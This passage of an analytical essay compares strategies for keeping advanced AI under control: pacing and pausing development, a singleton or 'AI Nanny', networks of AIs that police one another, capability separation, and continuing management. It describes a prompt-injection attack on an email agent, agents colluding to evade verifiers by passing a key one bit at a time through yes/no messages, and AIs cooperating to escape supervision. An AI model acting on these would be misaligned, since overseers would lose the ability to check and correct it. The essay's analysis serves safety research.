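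Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a much lower estimate of its effect. Using its model, the group estimates that the six-week delay to one company's training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He attributes the small effect to Anthropic's research continuing in the meantime, so the figure does not measure how fast rivals would catch up.

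Restricting the research itself would achieve more. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI was rapidly accelerating AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

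Rivals also limit how much time a company or country can gain by stopping. Amodei estimates that if Anthropic stopped completely, another American company could reach the same point within a few months, and that if every American company stopped, Chinese companies could reach it within about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and so will probably require an international agreement.

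### Whether Washington and Beijing will agree to slow down

Many people who build frontier AI want that option. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The companies are in a similar position to the ten that emptied the fishery, each of which could gain from a limit that bound the other nine.

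The two governments were less receptive in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Earlier in the year, though, China's top diplomat had said that Beijing was speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor.

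On 1 December 2026, the United States and China still had no agreement to slow AI development. Lifland was urging the United States to pause its own research and then try very hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland wanted the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. The theorems about uncontrollable machines don't apply to a ban or pause, but either one depends on rivals agreeing to it and being able to check that the others comply.

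### One AI that prevents the rest

Bostrom's singleton is a single decision-maker that would not need agreement from rivals. With a singleton, the world would no longer contain many uncoordinated systems, a premise on which several of the earlier difficulties depend. One decision-maker in charge of all ten fishing fleets could limit the total catch. If it also saw everything its separate parts saw, the results about controllers that observe different things would not apply to it.

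Turchin and colleagues discuss a limited version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, but it would not improve itself. It would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

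A simpler Nanny might be easier to control. The simplest one Turchin and colleagues imagine is a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The most advanced is as far above people as people are above apes, and is as hard to control as any other superintelligence. They hope for something in between, intelligent enough to catch dangerous projects but weak enough for people to manage. Nobody knows whether such a level exists, and it could disappear as dangerous projects become more sophisticated.

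The Nanny would also have to gain its power. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, China could treat that as an act of war, and a government that learned of such a plan might attack first. Turchin and colleagues would prefer a peaceful route, such as an AI so good at finding mutually beneficial deals that countries choose to unite. They also mention Daniel Dewey's proposal for a reactive AI, which would let other AIs exist and would step in only when one began to improve rapidly, to limit the danger.

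Even with a peaceful singleton, the world's safety would depend on one local solution. If that solution had a 5 per cent chance of a hidden and fatal flaw, the whole world would face that risk, and no other AI would be strong enough to correct the singleton. A perfectly obedient singleton would still need a goal, and the disagreements that produced the voting cycle would become a contest over who gives it orders.

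AI companies are already arguing about how much power to hand over to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses "handoverism", which means planning to let AIs take charge. He quotes an Axios report that executives are pushing back against the view, which they consider common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects handoverism. Mowshowitz opposes it too, but thinks every alternative he has seen is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

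### Many AIs that police one another

The third class of solutions relies on many AIs, so a flaw in one need not decide everyone's future. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system. A network of AIs, with more combined intelligence than any rogue AI, would detect the rogue and stop it from growing. The AIs would also have different goals, so one badly chosen goal could not shape the whole future.

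Solutions in this class rest on the claim that control need not fall behind as AI systems multiply, because each new AI can also help watch the others. Whether this help is enough depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. In the table, each AI is assumed to have an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Chance with one AI | Chance with ten AIs |
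|---|---|---|
| Any one AI goes wrong | 5% | 40% |
| A majority of the AIs go wrong | 5% | About 3 in a million |
| Every AI goes wrong | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Having ten AIs is far safer than having one if the safe ones can contain the others, but far more dangerous if they can't. Turchin and colleagues concede that a single AI might kill everyone quickly with an engineered virus or a very large nuclear bomb, but they think a large network of AIs could probably prevent this by watching one another closely. They leave open whether the network would last, collapse into war or fall under the control of one AI.

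The bottom two rows also depend on the failures being independent. As with Porter's safeguards, adding more AIs of the same kind can't remove the risk of a flaw they all share, or of a joint decision to turn against people.

### Managed misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on the most favourable row. In their 2025 preprint, they argue that if AIs have unrelated goals, the chance of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. They recommend an ecosystem of competing AIs, which they call managed misalignment.

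*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026; senior author Hector Zenil), the published version of the study, reports ten debates under two conditions. The topics included euthanasia, universal basic income, and how to stop people exploiting the Earth's resources even if this required radical changes to civilisation. In one condition, commercial models such as ChatGPT debated a human expert who made provocative arguments. In the other, open models debated each other, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for contrarian or extreme positions. The debaters took turns until they had made 50 comments, repeated themselves three times in a row or talked for 45 minutes.

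The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, using software to track each debater's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. They counted a sharp combined shift in these measures as a change of opinion. The commercial models seldom changed their opinions and kept to a few groups of related ideas. The open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the two troublemakers, and their comments formed more than 12 groups. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents this variety as a source of resilience. It adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them hard to push into harmful positions but would also make them harder to correct if they were already off course.

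The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. The two conditions differed in both the models and the troublemakers, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results also mainly show that subversive agents can sway open models. An AI that a well-meaning ally can talk out of a bad plan may be just as easy for an enemy to mislead, and in Vaid's networks, cheating spread because agents were open to influence. No agent in the debates tried to seize power, so the results can't show whether a diverse group would restrain a dangerous member.

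Somebody would also have to keep the population diverse. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reject central coordination by an AI because the coordinator would be another uncontrollable agent. But if most customers bought the same model, the diversity would disappear. They ask organisations to prevent this, which would make those organisations controllers that have to agree on a target and monitor the market.

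### Keeping dangerous capabilities apart

In their position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) start from the same fact as Spera's theorem, that some harms require several capabilities at once. They propose giving each agent only some of those capabilities and controlling every channel through which agents could combine them. This denies the premise that a useful system must contain an agent able to do everything.

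For example, if an email assistant is a single agent that can read private mail, browse the web and send messages, a web page with hidden instructions could get it to send the user's bank details to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would divide the work among three agents. One summarises the mail but can't send anything, another reads web pages in a sealed environment, and a third sends only what a verifier has approved. To leak the bank details, the agents would have to pass them along a channel where the verifier could block them.

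Each check is easier than judging a whole mind. For example, the verifier might only have to confirm that a message contains no account numbers. But Hyland and colleagues accept that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. They call for theorems about when local guarantees still hold as agents delegate work and combine their results, and say that without such theorems the design is a rule of thumb. The paper reports no experiments.

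The design also has to survive competition. Turchin and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Eric Drexler, in which many narrow AI services replace a single general agent. They cite the writer Gwern's objection that such tools tend to become agents because agents are more efficient. A company that removed the verifier would have a faster email assistant, and its customers might not notice the added risk. Hyland and colleagues also suggest using a general model to discover methods that narrower agents then carry out, so somebody would still have to build and control the general model.

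### An artificial organisation

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working system built on a related principle. Companies have one person request a payment and another approve it because they don't assume that every employee is honest. The system applies this separation of duties to AI agents that write documents. A Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks its claims against the sources, and a Critic judges whether the argument is clear and complete without seeing the sources. The software blocks the Critic's access to them, whereas a human reviewer might break a rule against looking.

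Across 474 projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and flagged 52 per cent as containing at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first and last drafts. Completed projects cost an average of 29 cents each.

In one case, Waites asked for a summary of the themes in a body of research but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. On its third attempt, the Composer produced a plain list, which the Critic gave 28 points. On the fourth, although no one had told it to refuse, it refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which the Critic gave 85.

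These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the separation of duties caused the improvement. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a team whose members could all see the sources. The Critic's scores had to reach 85 before a document could pass, so a rise between first and last drafts is partly built into the process. Random decisions would also have produced the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites takes as a sign that the Corroborator was discriminating. People supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself.

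### What collusion would do

Both designs fail if the agents collude to evade the checks. Adding more checkers does not help if they all collude with the planner, because every harmful plan still gets through.

Blocking most communication may not prevent this. An agent allowed to send only "yes" or "no" can pass a 128-bit encryption key in 128 messages if the receiver knows the code. Hyland and colleagues consider collusion especially serious among agents that share goals, training data or ways of communicating, and recommend monitoring patterns of messages as well as their content. Waites's agents all ran on models from one family, Claude 4.5, so they may have had similar blind spots even though they saw different documents.

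Using models from several developers would make shared flaws less likely, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to collude. If two AIs with different goals could both gain by escaping supervision, they would have a reason to cooperate until they escaped. The network proposed by Turchin and colleagues relies on AIs cooperating to police rogue AIs, and their ability to cooperate would also help them act together against people.

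Neither design extends easily beyond one organisation. Waites could decide which files each agent opened, and Hyland and colleagues assume a designer who can set every agent's permissions. Nobody has this authority over the whole internet, where one person can run an agent that reads private mail and a stranger can run one that sends messages. To separate capabilities worldwide, governments would have to agree on the permissions and enforce them everywhere, which would be difficult for many of the same reasons as a ban.

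### People inside the AI

Solutions in the fourth class deny the premise that people and the AI are separate. If a person's own mind becomes the core of a superintelligence, through brain implants or as a copy running on a computer, there are no longer two agents whose goals have to match. Rudnick's argument that people can't limit something more intelligent than themselves would also no longer apply, because some people would be superintelligent.

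Everyone else would still face a superintelligence whose values might differ from theirs. Turchin and colleagues admit that the ethics of the person at the core would then be crucial. One of their suggestions is to run a single copied mind at very high speed as an "AI king" that prevents anyone from creating other superintelligences. This would combine the dangers of a singleton with those of an absolute monarch. They also say that copying a mind is far away, if it is possible at all.

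In other versions, a network of people with enhanced brains might become superintelligent together, or a company or country might gradually do so as its people and AIs improved one another. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that self-improving organisations were the most plausible route to a mild form of superintelligence. Such an organisation could preserve human influence as long as it still needed people.

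Bostrom objects that a more powerful AI may later emerge inside such a system and no longer need its human members. If an organisation's AIs make 1,000 decisions an hour and its staff can review 20, people see only 2 per cent of them. A rival that skipped the reviews could move faster. Turchin and colleagues conclude that any such system would need its own AI police to prevent a second transition, so the fourth class depends on the third, or on a ban.

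### Safety as continuing management

Most AI companies currently work in a way that fits none of the four classes. They try to keep each new model safe enough for now and expect to improve their methods before the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small.

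Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's standards are far from adequate for superintelligence. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.

Mowshowitz's essay on handoverism describes a more specific version by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would monitor AIs and keep the aligned ones ahead of the misaligned ones, so that no misaligned AI became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will fail at this on the present course and quickly lose control. His plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

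Proponents of continuing management deny that people must find one permanent method at the start. This is reasonable, since people have kept aircraft safe for decades through ongoing work. But aircraft crash one at a time, and investigators learn from each crash. Nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, so managers would have to learn enough from smaller failures and near misses to prevent it.

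Managers would also have to protect their ability to keep managing. When a boiler breaks down on a winter evening, the room may still be at 20 degrees, well within the safe set, but the thermostat can no longer keep it there. Similarly, a world in which AI ran every power station perfectly and nobody else knew how might be pleasant to live in but impossible to correct. Managers therefore need a smaller safe set than G, containing only those states from which people can keep the world acceptable for another year and leave their successors able to do the same.

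If such a set exists, and the risk of leaving it falls fast enough from year to year, continuing management solves the global version as defined earlier. Ellen would reply that no such set exists for self-sufficient machinery. The methods people will need in 50 years have not been invented yet, so people might also succeed without being able to show in advance that they would. But if managers promise only to do their best, without saying which outcomes they will prevent, for how long and with what chance of failure, they have replaced the global problem with an easier one.

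Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Every manager needs that option, but if only one company stopped, its rivals would keep building AI. Continuing management therefore works as a global solution only if people can also make everyone else stop.
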